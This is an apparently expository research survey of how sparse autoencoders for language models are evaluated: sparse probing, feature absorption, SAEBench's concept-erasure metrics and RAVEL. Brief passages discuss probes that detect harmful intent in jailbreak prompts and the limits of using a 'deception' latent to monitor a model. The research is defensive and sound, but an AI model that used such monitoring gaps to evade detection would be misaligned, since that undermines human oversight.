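A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a latent represents the concept in the dataset's name. Kantamneni and colleagues took the best single latent for each dataset and had GPT-4o describe it. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best latent had an AUC of 0.782, and GPT-4o described it as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". For male historical figures, the best latent responded to references to women. A classifier can use that latent by reversing the sign, but a researcher who named it after the task would give it the opposite of the correct label.

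Sometimes a mismatch of this kind led to a real finding. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, yet it seemed to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the last character of each text and found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. This is a small discovery about the dataset, since they had not been looking for the flaw and confirmed it directly in the data. But the ordinary probe could have revealed it too, because it was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text.

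A second case is more favourable to SAEs. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with CoLA's labels did look ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 of the sentences. Logistic regression also pointed to the errors. On the mislabelled sentences alone, however, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This makes sense because a probe with many weights can learn the mistakes in its training labels, whereas the latent's direction was fixed before those labels were used.

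Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have one advantage in this kind of work, because a set of latents can separate several independent patterns. An ordinary probe has a single direction, so studying the texts that activate it will at best reveal the most important pattern. Public websites also already describe many SAE latents.

### The harmful-intent experiment

In a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested their probes on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A probe that had only learned the style of the jailbreaks in its training set would fail on new ones. The team thought a probe on a few good latents would be less likely to fail in this way.

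Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing this result and others from the same period. They also said they had become less confident in the argument that led them to expect an advantage from SAEs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the results are not fully independent, although the studies use different tasks.

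### Why an SAE probe starts at a disadvantage

An SAE computes its latents from the activation and nothing else, so they can't contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. In symbols, if $C$ is the concept, $x$ the activation, $z$ the latents and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, then

$$I(C;\hat{x}) \le I(C;z) \le I(C;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

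The toy SAE with latents for French, recipes and French recipes illustrates the loss. With $K = 1$, it described the activation (3, 3.5) by setting the French-recipe latent to 4.6. It describes (2, 4.25) the same way, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.25 is also 4.6, even though this activation has less French and more recipe. A probe on the activations could learn to tell the two apart, but no probe on the latents could.

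The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, however, and real probes fall short of that because their training data is limited and because ordinary probes are linear. The limited data is why Kantamneni and colleagues had to run the experiment. The linearity matters because an SAE's ReLU sets negative values to zero, which lets an SAE probe make some distinctions that a linear probe can't. Suppose a concept is present when some entry of the activation is 2 or −2 and absent when it is 0. No single threshold on that entry separates the cases. But if one latent responds to positive values and another to negative ones, their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a threshold of 1 works. This is a counterexample to one commenter's argument on the DeepMind post that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can, because latents are "basically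 linear" functions of the activation. SAE probes could therefore have won, so the negative results are evidence about current SAEs that doesn't follow from the inequality alone.

A latent that carries less information than the activation may still first alert a researcher to a new concept, so the inequality doesn't count against using SAEs to find them either.

### What failure at probing means

In a discussion of the DeepMind post, Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped design SAEBench, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He expects that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks it would be fairer to have a person choose which latents a probe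 may rely on, based on what they mean.

Nanda replied that he would have accepted SAE probes that did slightly worse, but a clear gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. He distinguished three hopes people had for SAEs: finding things nobody anticipated, representing concepts crisply, and breaking activations down completely. His team had tested the last two. He still considered the first promising, though a weaker claim by itself.

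Nanda's second explanation matters a great deal for discovery. The commenter quoted above imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always agrees with the benchmark's idea of harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept exactly would lose points in a probing test because the labels follow the human definition, even though "schmarmful" is the better find for someone studying the model. A low sparse-probing score could therefore mean that the SAE found a concept like this or that it missed the concept. The "living room" latent is hard to excuse in this way if the model understands the phrase equally well in French and uses one representation for both languages. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test whether it does.

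### Why sparsity rewards a gap

A concept can also be spread across several latents, so that the latent that appears to represent it does so incompletely. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a systematic form of this in *A is for Absorption*, called feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

Suppose that the model represents "mammal" and "pig" by perpendicular directions of length 1, so the activation for a cow is just the mammal direction and the activation for a pig is the sum of both. The natural SAE has a latent for each direction, so the mammal latent fires at 1 on a cow and both latents fire at 1 on a pig. But the SAE can use one fewer active latent on pigs by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent. The pig latent then reconstructs the whole activation by itself, and the mammal latent can stay off. Nothing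 changes on cows and the reconstruction is still perfect, but the mammal latent now fires only on mammals other than pigs.

Chanin and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty favours this. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If pigs appear with probability $p_{\text{pig}}$ and other mammals with probability $p_{\text{other}}$, the expected sum of the two latent values is

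$$p_{\text{pig}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}.$$

With $p_{\text{pig}} = 0.05$ and $p_{\text{other}} = 0.20$, the sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. In the proof, the combined direction can be longer than the others. Many SAEs keep all directions at length 1, so the pig latent has to fire at about 1.41 to compensate. The sum is then 0.27, still below 0.30. Reconstruction error is zero in all of these cases, so the lower penalty gives absorption the lower total loss.

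The proof covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that training will reach one of them. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny SAE on four synthetic features, including a general and a specific one with these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the specific feature occurred only with the general one, the SAE learned the "except" pattern. The direction of the general latent still matched the true feature perfectly, so a researcher who looked only at directions would have missed the problem.

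### The latent that skipped "short"

In real models, Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, because a word's first letter can be labeled automatically. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations and found the latent that best matched the probe. They judged latents by precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall, the share of correct cases on which it fires. The F1 score combines the two.

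In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent for words that start with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. It overlapped with the probe's direction about a fifth as much as the main latent did but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

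To check that this overlap mattered to the model, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" while zero-ablating latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed only the part of that latent that pointed along the probe's direction and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model had been getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that anyone would have labelled "short".

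Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. None of the latents matched the ordinary probes. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser SAEs, and low precision and high recall in less sparse ones.

### How SAEBench scores absorption

Chanin and colleagues first measured absorption by counting cases like "short", in which the main latents did not fire and one other latent had a dominant effect on the model's answer. This tests what the model uses, but it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the information about the first letter to a later token, so ablating latents at the original word changes little. The count also misses cases in which several latents share the effect, and those in which the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. Such weak firing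 appeared with the synthetic features as soon as the general feature varied in strength, when its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the ablation with a geometric measure. They take the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, set aside a fifth for testing, and train a probe for each starting letter on the rest. They then use sparse probing to find the main latents for each letter. The best single latent always counts, and they add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless feature splitting, as when one latent covers capital L and another covers lower-case l.

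The score for a test token depends on how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction $p$, which is the latent's value $a_i$ times the overlap $d_i \cdot p$ between its direction and the probe's. If the main latents together contribute less than the whole activation does, and other latents make up some of the difference, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

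where "abs" stands for the absorbing latents. Suppose the activation for some S-word has a component of 9 along the probe's direction. The main latent fires at 4 with an overlap of 0.5 and contributes 2. A latent for the word itself fires at 50 with an overlap of 0.12 and contributes 6. The score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, so three quarters of what the SAE represents about the first letter is in the wrong place.

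A token with no absorption gets a score of 0, and the final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If the other three tokens in a test of four scored 0, the average would be about 0.19. SAEBench reports one minus this average, here 0.81, so that higher is better.

The definition has thresholds for how closely a latent must match the probe before it counts as absorbing, but the published settings effectively disable them, so any latent outside the main group counts if its contribution is positive. In a crowded activation space, some latents will overlap slightly with the probe's direction by chance, and these can raise the score without any real absorption. Such latents probably don't explain the overall pattern, because they should be more common at high L0, when more latents fire at once, and Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption there.

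The absorption score uses the probe as ground truth at every stage. The probe determines the test tokens and the direction, and its labels are used to identify the main latents. This is reasonable for spelling, where the labels are certain, but a concept that nobody has labelled has no probe and so can't be scored. SAEBench's absorption result covers only the 26 starting letters. Using it to judge how an SAE treats concepts such as fraud or flattery assumes that those concepts form similar hierarchies.

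Sparse probing is a poor substitute for this test. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S. If it never fired on other words, and half the test words started with S, its accuracy would be 97.5%. A reader couldn't tell from that accuracy that the missed words had something in common.

### Measuring absorption without labels

More recent work tries to avoid using a probe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs trained on images and sets out requirements for a sensible hierarchy of latents. One is that a general latent should fire whenever a more specific one below it does. The score for this is the share of the specific latent's activations on which the general one is also active. If a latent for tennis rackets fires on 200 images and the latent for tennis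 fires on 150 of those, the score is 0.75. The calculation uses only the latents' values, so it needs no labeled images.

They also distinguish a soft form of absorption, in which the general latent keeps firing but gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. Suppose the racket latent fires at 1, 2 and 3 on three images and the tennis latent fires at 3, 2 and 1. The first measure gives a perfect score because both latents are always active, but the rank correlation between their values is −1, which reveals the soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues report that both forms systematically damage the hierarchies in current SAEs, which extends the finding beyond spelling and language models.

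Their measures still need to know which latents belong together, either from the design of the SAE or from a hierarchy that someone builds afterwards. A hierarchy built by linking latents that often fire together won't link a general latent to a specific one that has completely replaced it, because the two never fire together. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder might reveal absorption without any labels. In their toy experiments, the general latent's decoder direction was the pure concept, but its encoder had a negative component for the specific concept, which stopped the general latent from firing. They caution that such a mismatch could have other causes.

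### Browsing latents without labels

Someone looking for unexpected concepts usually starts with the texts on which a latent fires most strongly. For the S latent, these would be words that start with S, and the obvious label would seem correct. She can check the latent's precision by reading more of the texts on which it fires. Checking its recall is much harder, because she has to search all the texts on which it doesn't fire and needs an independent way to recognise the cases it missed. She could list every word that starts with S, but she has no such list for a concept she has only just come across.

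The gaps do little harm if she only takes an idea from the latent and then tests it without the SAE, as in the headline example, provided the latent fired often enough for her to notice the concept. They are more dangerous if she relies on the latent itself, for instance to estimate how common a behaviour is or to monitor a model for deception. If a latent labelled "deception" never fires during a conversation, the model may have been honest, or narrower latents may have fired instead on the kinds of deception that occurred.

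## What do spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation measure?

When a latent captures only part of a concept, deleting that latent leaves behind the part that other latents hold. SAEBench tests concept deletion with two related metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR automates SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) in which a person inspects the latents a classifier relies on in order to repair it.

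### Repairing a classifier by hand

If every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier can label them all correctly using only gender, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Most remedies require some labelled examples that break the pattern, such as female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases where nobody has such examples, for instance because each class in a dataset comes from a different source. They also mention models trained on human approval, where approval and good behaviour might coincide throughout training.

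They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, they trained a linear classifier to tell male professors from female nurses. They then estimated how much setting each latent to zero would change the classifier's predictions, and kept the 67 latents with the largest effects. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which output tokens became more or less likely when they set it to zero. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

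The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and more training on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
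| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer would be right if read as a guess about gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. By this measure, SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias.

Marks and colleagues made the repair without gender labels, using profession labels for the biased set and unlabelled general text to interpret the latents. They used gender labels only for the test and for the comparison in the fourth row, which they call the "feature skyline". They included it to show what someone with extra information could achieve, but it did no better on average than their own reading of the latents, and it did worse on the worst group.

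The researchers who judged the latents had built the gender problem into the data themselves, so they knew what to expect. If they had not suspected gender, recognising it in the latents would count as a discovery, with the balanced test set as the independent check. The experiment shows that SHIFT works without labels for the unwanted cue, but it doesn't test whether someone unaware of the cue would notice it, and gender is an easy cue to recognise.

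The procedure only works if people can interpret the units, though. Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons and abandoned it because they could interpret almost none of them, so they had no basis for deciding which to delete.

### How SAEBench automates the repair

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs, and SAEBench adopted it as SCR. The benchmark again trains a linear probe on a biased set of male professors and female nurses. It also trains a second probe to detect gender, using gender labels, and uses this probe to rank the latents. Each latent gets an attribution score,

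$$I = (d \cdot P)(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction, $P$ is the gender probe's weights, and the two averages are the latent's mean values on biographies of women and of men. If $d \cdot P$ is 0.5 and the latent averages 3 on women and 1 on men, its score is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A latent that averages 3 on both gets 0, however well its direction matches the probe's.

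The benchmark takes the latents with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and zero-ablates them. It then adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and applies the biased probe to the result. Any gender information in that remainder survives, since no latent contains it. The final score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

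All three terms are accuracies at classifying profession on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased probe before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy of the same probe afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If they are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.43, so ablating the latents achieved 43% of the possible improvement. A negative score would mean that ablation lowered the biased probe's accuracy.

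SCR works only if the biased probe has learned some of both cues, gender and profession. If the probe already relies almost entirely on profession, there is nothing to correct. The two cues give the same answer on half of the balanced set and opposite answers on the other half, where a prediction that is right about one must be wrong about the other. The average of the probe's accuracies on gender and profession therefore can't exceed 75%. The original classifier in the SHIFT experiment had accuracies of 61.9% and 87.4%, an average of 74.7%.

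In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. They trained the Gemma probes with smaller batches so that the probes would learn more about gender, and they reversed the task, deleting profession latents to improve gender classification. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but it shows that the experimenter chooses which of two known concepts to call "spurious".

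The number of deleted latents also affects the result. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for 20 because a person could still inspect that many. Architectures rank in roughly the same order when between 5 and 50 latents are deleted, but not at 500. For one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives an SCR score of 0.13 with 2 latents deleted, 0.37 with 20, 0.41 with 50 and 0.33 with 100. One likely reason for the fall is that lower-ranked latents also carry information about the concept the probe should keep.

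SAEBench runs SCR on eight pairs of classes:

| Dataset | Cue to remove | Pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Gender | Professor and nurse; architect and journalist; surgeon and psychologist; attorney and teacher |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | Books and CDs/vinyl; software and electronics; pet supplies and office products; industrial/scientific and toys/games |

### The noticing step

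In SHIFT, a person reads the latents and notices that many are unrelated to the task. SCR replaces that person's judgment with a label for the unwanted cue. Someone must already know that gender is the problem before the test begins, so SCR leaves out the step closest to discovery. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, this way of choosing latents corresponds to the "feature skyline", the comparison in which Marks and colleagues used gender labels.

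SCR therefore measures how cleanly someone can delete a cue they already know about. Two SAEs could have the same score but very different latents for gender. In the first, the latents fire on pronouns and first names, so anyone reading them would see the problem. In the second, they fire on odd mixtures of text that happen to differ between men's and women's biographies. Someone using SHIFT could probably repair the classifier with the first SAE but not with the second.

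Karvonen and colleagues considered replacing the person with a language model as the judge, but decided against it for SAEBench because of the cost and the judge's possible biases. Without a judge, SCR takes about 6 minutes per SAE on one graphics card, after 22 minutes of setup. They also report that the latents chosen by the probe are interpretable and match the intended concepts, according to both human evaluation and a language model. If so, SAEs like my second example should be uncommon for these cues.

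The 2024 paper did test a version with a judge. This version ranked latents by their effect on the biased probe, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated how closely each one related to a list of concepts, using five texts on which the latent fired strongly and the five output tokens it promoted most. Karvonen and colleagues refined the prompt on 60 hand-labelled examples, after which the judge's agreement with those labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for TPP, although an untrained SAE did relatively well on TPP without the filter.

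These correlations support using the cheaper method to rank SAEs. They are weaker evidence about whether the judge would notice unprompted that a latent relates to gender, because an example in its prompt already listed gender among the concepts to rate. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on people's hypotheses about what an SAE should learn, and so can overlook important latents.

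### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide. TPP needs only texts sorted into classes, so it is easier to apply to new datasets. SAEBench runs TPP on five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories from Amazon reviews (toys and games, phones and accessories, industrial and scientific, musical instruments, and electronics).

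For each class, the benchmark trains a probe to tell texts in that class from a random mix of the others. It selects the latents that contribute most towards the class, this time keeping the sign of the attribution score, and zero-ablates them. It then measures every probe's accuracy. Ablating good latents for "dentist" should lower the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the accountant probe's.

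Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Latents deleted | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Accountant | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Dentist | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Filmmaker | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The targeted probes lose 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25, an average of 0.30. The six other combinations lose 0.12 in total, an average of 0.02. The formula that Karvonen and colleagues give is

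$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_{i,j} - A_j),$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after deletion of the latents for class $i$. Taken literally, it gives −0.30 − (−0.02) = −0.28, so better SAEs would get lower scores. Yet the published scores are positive, and higher is better.

The benchmark's output shows that the reported score is the printed formula with its sign reversed, which explains the discrepancy. The SAE in the invented example would therefore get 0.28. A results file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, covers a Matryoshka SAE with about 33,000 latents on layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B. With 20 latents deleted per class, it lists an intended difference of 0.3336, an unintended difference of 0.1195 and a total of 0.2141, the first minus the second.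 These differences must be falls in accuracy, because with 500 latents deleted the intended difference for one profession reaches 0.492, about what a nearly perfect probe would lose by dropping to 50% accuracy.

### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues designed both metrics to test completeness, meaning that a small set of latents captures a whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts have different latents. They chose zero-ablation because steering can succeed without completeness. Strongly steering a few important latents may change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept, but setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the set includes every latent that carries it.

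Suppose one latent responds to "she", another to women's first names and a third to women's colleges. Deleting only the first is a failure of completeness, because the biased probe can still infer gender from the other two.

An SAE can fail to isolate a concept even when it reconstructs the activations perfectly. Suppose the activations have one direction for women and another for nurses, each with strength 1 or 0. The biased probe adds 0.6 for a woman and 0.4 for a nurse, and classifies the person as a nurse if the total is above 0.3. It classifies male professors (0), male nurses (0.4) and female nurses (1.0) correctly but misclassifies female professors (0.6), so its accuracy is 75%. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, deleting the latent for women gives all nurses 0.4 and all professors 0, so the probe classifies everyone correctly and the SCR score is 1.

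Suppose another SAE also has a latent for female nurses, which replaces the two broad latents on those biographies, much like the French-recipe latent in the earlier example. It fires only on women, so the gender probe selects it along with the latent for women. Deleting both removes the information that a female nurse is a nurse. The total for female nurses falls to 0 and the probe misclassifies them as professors. Its accuracy stays at 75%, so the SCR score is 0, even though both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly.

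The TPP results for the Matryoshka SAE show both problems in a real case:

| Latents deleted per class | Professions: targeted fall | Professions: other fall | Professions: score | Products: targeted fall | Products: other fall | Products: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.122 | 0.264 | 0.169 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| 20 | 0.436 | 0.204 | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.035 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.150 | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.336 |
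| 500 | 0.466 | 0.376 | 0.090 | 0.435 | 0.096 | 0.339 |

For professions, deleting the first ten latents causes most of the targeted probe's loss in accuracy, and deleting more mainly harms the other probes. For products, deleting latents does little harm to the other probes, but 20 are far from enough to get the full effect on the targeted one. In one product category, the targeted probe loses only 0.06 with 20 latents deleted, compared with 0.456 with 500. At the standard setting of 20, the two datasets therefore have similar scores for opposite reasons, and SAEBench averages them into 0.214. A researcher choosing an SAE would do better to look at the targeted probe's loss and the other probes' losses separately.

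TPP can detect unintended damage only to classes that have a probe. If deleting the dentist latents also removed information about sarcasm or the writer's age from the activation, the score would not change. SCR has a similar limitation, since damage counts only if it affects classification of the one concept meant to be preserved.

Both metrics take little compute because they use stored activations and never run the rest of the language model. A fall in probe accuracy therefore shows that a linear classifier can no longer read the concept from the edited activation, but not that the model relied on those latents.

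## What do RAVEL and the unlearning test measure?

RAVEL and the unlearning test run the rest of the language model on the edited activation and score the model's answers, which SCR and TPP do not. They can therefore show that changing some latents changes what the model does. In RAVEL, the edit should replace one fact about a person or place and leave related facts unchanged. In the unlearning test, the edit should make the model fail questions on one subject but still answer questions on others.

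### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 7,000 entities of five types: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has its own attributes, which for cities are country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher wants to change the country of Paris to that of Tokyo. She runs the model on a sentence about each city and encodes the activation on the last token of each name. She then copies Tokyo's values into Paris's list for the latents that she thinks represent the country, and leaves the rest as they were. Here is an invented example:

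| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Paris after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in France | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Located in Japan | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| French-speaking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Japanese-speaking | 0 | 3 | 0 |

She decodes the edited list and replaces the model's original activation with the result. If the edit works, the model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". If the SAE had one latent for French-speaking cities in France instead of separate latents for country and language, she could not change the country without affecting the language.

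This operation is called an interchange intervention. Huang and colleagues prefer it to setting latents to arbitrary values because the model produces each copied value on real text.

RAVEL has two component scores. Cause is the share of tests in which the targeted attribute changes to the second entity's value. Isolation is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

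$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

Suppose edits to the country latents produce the new country in 80% of tests, while the continent stays the same in 60% and the language in 50%. The Cause score is 0.80, the Isolation score is (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two, 0.675. The researcher repeats this with each attribute as the target and averages the results.

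A score of 0.5 doesn't show that an edit can change one attribute without changing the others. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, and an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect gets 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolation, so both average 0.5. Both can score higher if the two cities share a value for an attribute, because the model then gives the expected answer with either edit.

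### The learned mask

The invented latents above have convenient labels, but a real SAE has thousands of latents without any. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use labelled examples to train a mask that selects which latents to copy. Each latent gets a number $m$, and during training its value is a blend of the two entities' values:

$$z = \left(1 - \sigma(m/T)\right) z_{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m/T)\, z_{\text{Tokyo}}.$$

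The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose a latent has the value 4 on Paris and 10 on Tokyo, and $m$ is 0.5. At $T = 1$ the blend is 62% Tokyo, which gives 7.7. At $T = 0.1$ it is over 99% Tokyo, which gives almost exactly 10. Training can therefore adjust the mask gradually at first, and by the end each latent is either copied or left alone.

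SAEBench uses as attributes the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. It trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the target attribute and half preserving the others, and tests it on 3,000 more.

The search for latents is therefore supervised, as in sparse probing, even though the SAE was trained without supervision. In the original study, Huang and colleagues list the SAE as an unsupervised method, but they also used labels to select its latents, with a linear classifier trained to predict each attribute.

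RAVEL also doesn't require the set of selected latents to be small enough to read. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) introduced the use of a learned mask to select SAE latents for RAVEL. For the best SAE at one layer, the mask for changing a city's country copied about 70% of the active latents. A researcher using this mask would still have to work out which of those latents represented the country.

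### How close SAEs come to a supervised method

Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly weak model. They narrowed the task to 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, and tried to change one of these attributes without changing the other. As a baseline, they applied the same mask to the individual entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) as the upper reference point. DAS uses labelled interventions to learn new directions for each attribute instead of choosing from an existing set.

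These are the results at layer 1 for two of the SAEs, in percent:

| Method | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Continent changed | Country kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| TopK SAE from OpenAI | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Standard ReLU SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |

At layer 5, the TopK SAE scored 70 on both tasks, slightly below the neurons. The other SAEs did worse than the neurons at every layer tested.

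The neurons' scores may reflect very little separation between country and continent. The mask copied 89% of the neurons to change the country, which is close to replacing the whole city, and only 12% to change the continent, which is close to doing nothing. If nearly half the pairs of cities were on the same continent, these edits would get about half the continent answers right and nearly all the country answers, much like the results in the table. The TopK SAE shows the same pattern, so its score of 73 is probably weak evidence that it separates the two attributes at all.

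Some of the damage comes from imperfect reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the ReLU SAE's output and made no edit, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% for the TopK SAE. SAEBench's version of RAVEL has the same weakness, because it leaves out the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding this remainder back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. This is probably because the remainder still contains information about the original city, which works against the edit.

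In the original study, Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Llama2-7B and found that they did modestly better than the crudest edit, replacing the whole activation. On entities held out of training, the SAE scored 48.6% and replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, while a version of DAS trained to preserve the other attributes scored 60.1%. Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, including latitude and longitude, and country and language. The standard example, changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French, is therefore one of the hardest cases. An SAE might score low on such a pair because the model stores the two attributes together, rather than because of a flaw in the SAE.

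A supervised method gives some idea of how much separation the model allows. Karvonen and colleagues trained DAS and a mask together and reached a Disentangle score of 0.87, which they call the skyline. The combination had more trainable parameters than the mask alone, and they trained it for ten passes over the data instead of two. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, with only 0.2% variation between runs.

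The gap extends beyond facts about cities. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used similar masks to find variables in a model's reasoning, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. On science questions for schoolchildren, swapping this variable in Gemma-2-2B had the predicted effect in 76% of cases with DAS, 63% with neurons and 54% with SAE latents, averaged over layers. When the variable was whether to carry the one in addition, all three methods scored between 31% and 33%. Atticus Geiger helped develop DAS and worked on all three of these comparisons, so the skyline in SAEBench, measured by a different team, is useful confirmation.

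### Attributes that are not on the list

RAVEL can't detect an attribute that nobody has listed. For example, SAEBench leaves out timezone, which the original dataset includes. If the latents for a city's country also carried its timezone, copying them would change both, but the Isolation score would not fall. An SAE would also get no credit for a clean latent for port cities, since none of the prompts are about ports. The selection of entities and templates further limits the test to facts that the model already states reliably.

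The interchange is still valuable for discovery in the more demanding sense, where the claim is that a model uses an unexpected variable. If a researcher suspected that a model represented whether a city was a port, she could copy the relevant latents from an inland city into a port city's representation and see whether the model's answers about shipping changed. RAVEL gives some indication of how cleanly an SAE would let her do this. But she would first have to suspect that the variable was there, and then write prompts that reveal it.

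### Suppressing a subject

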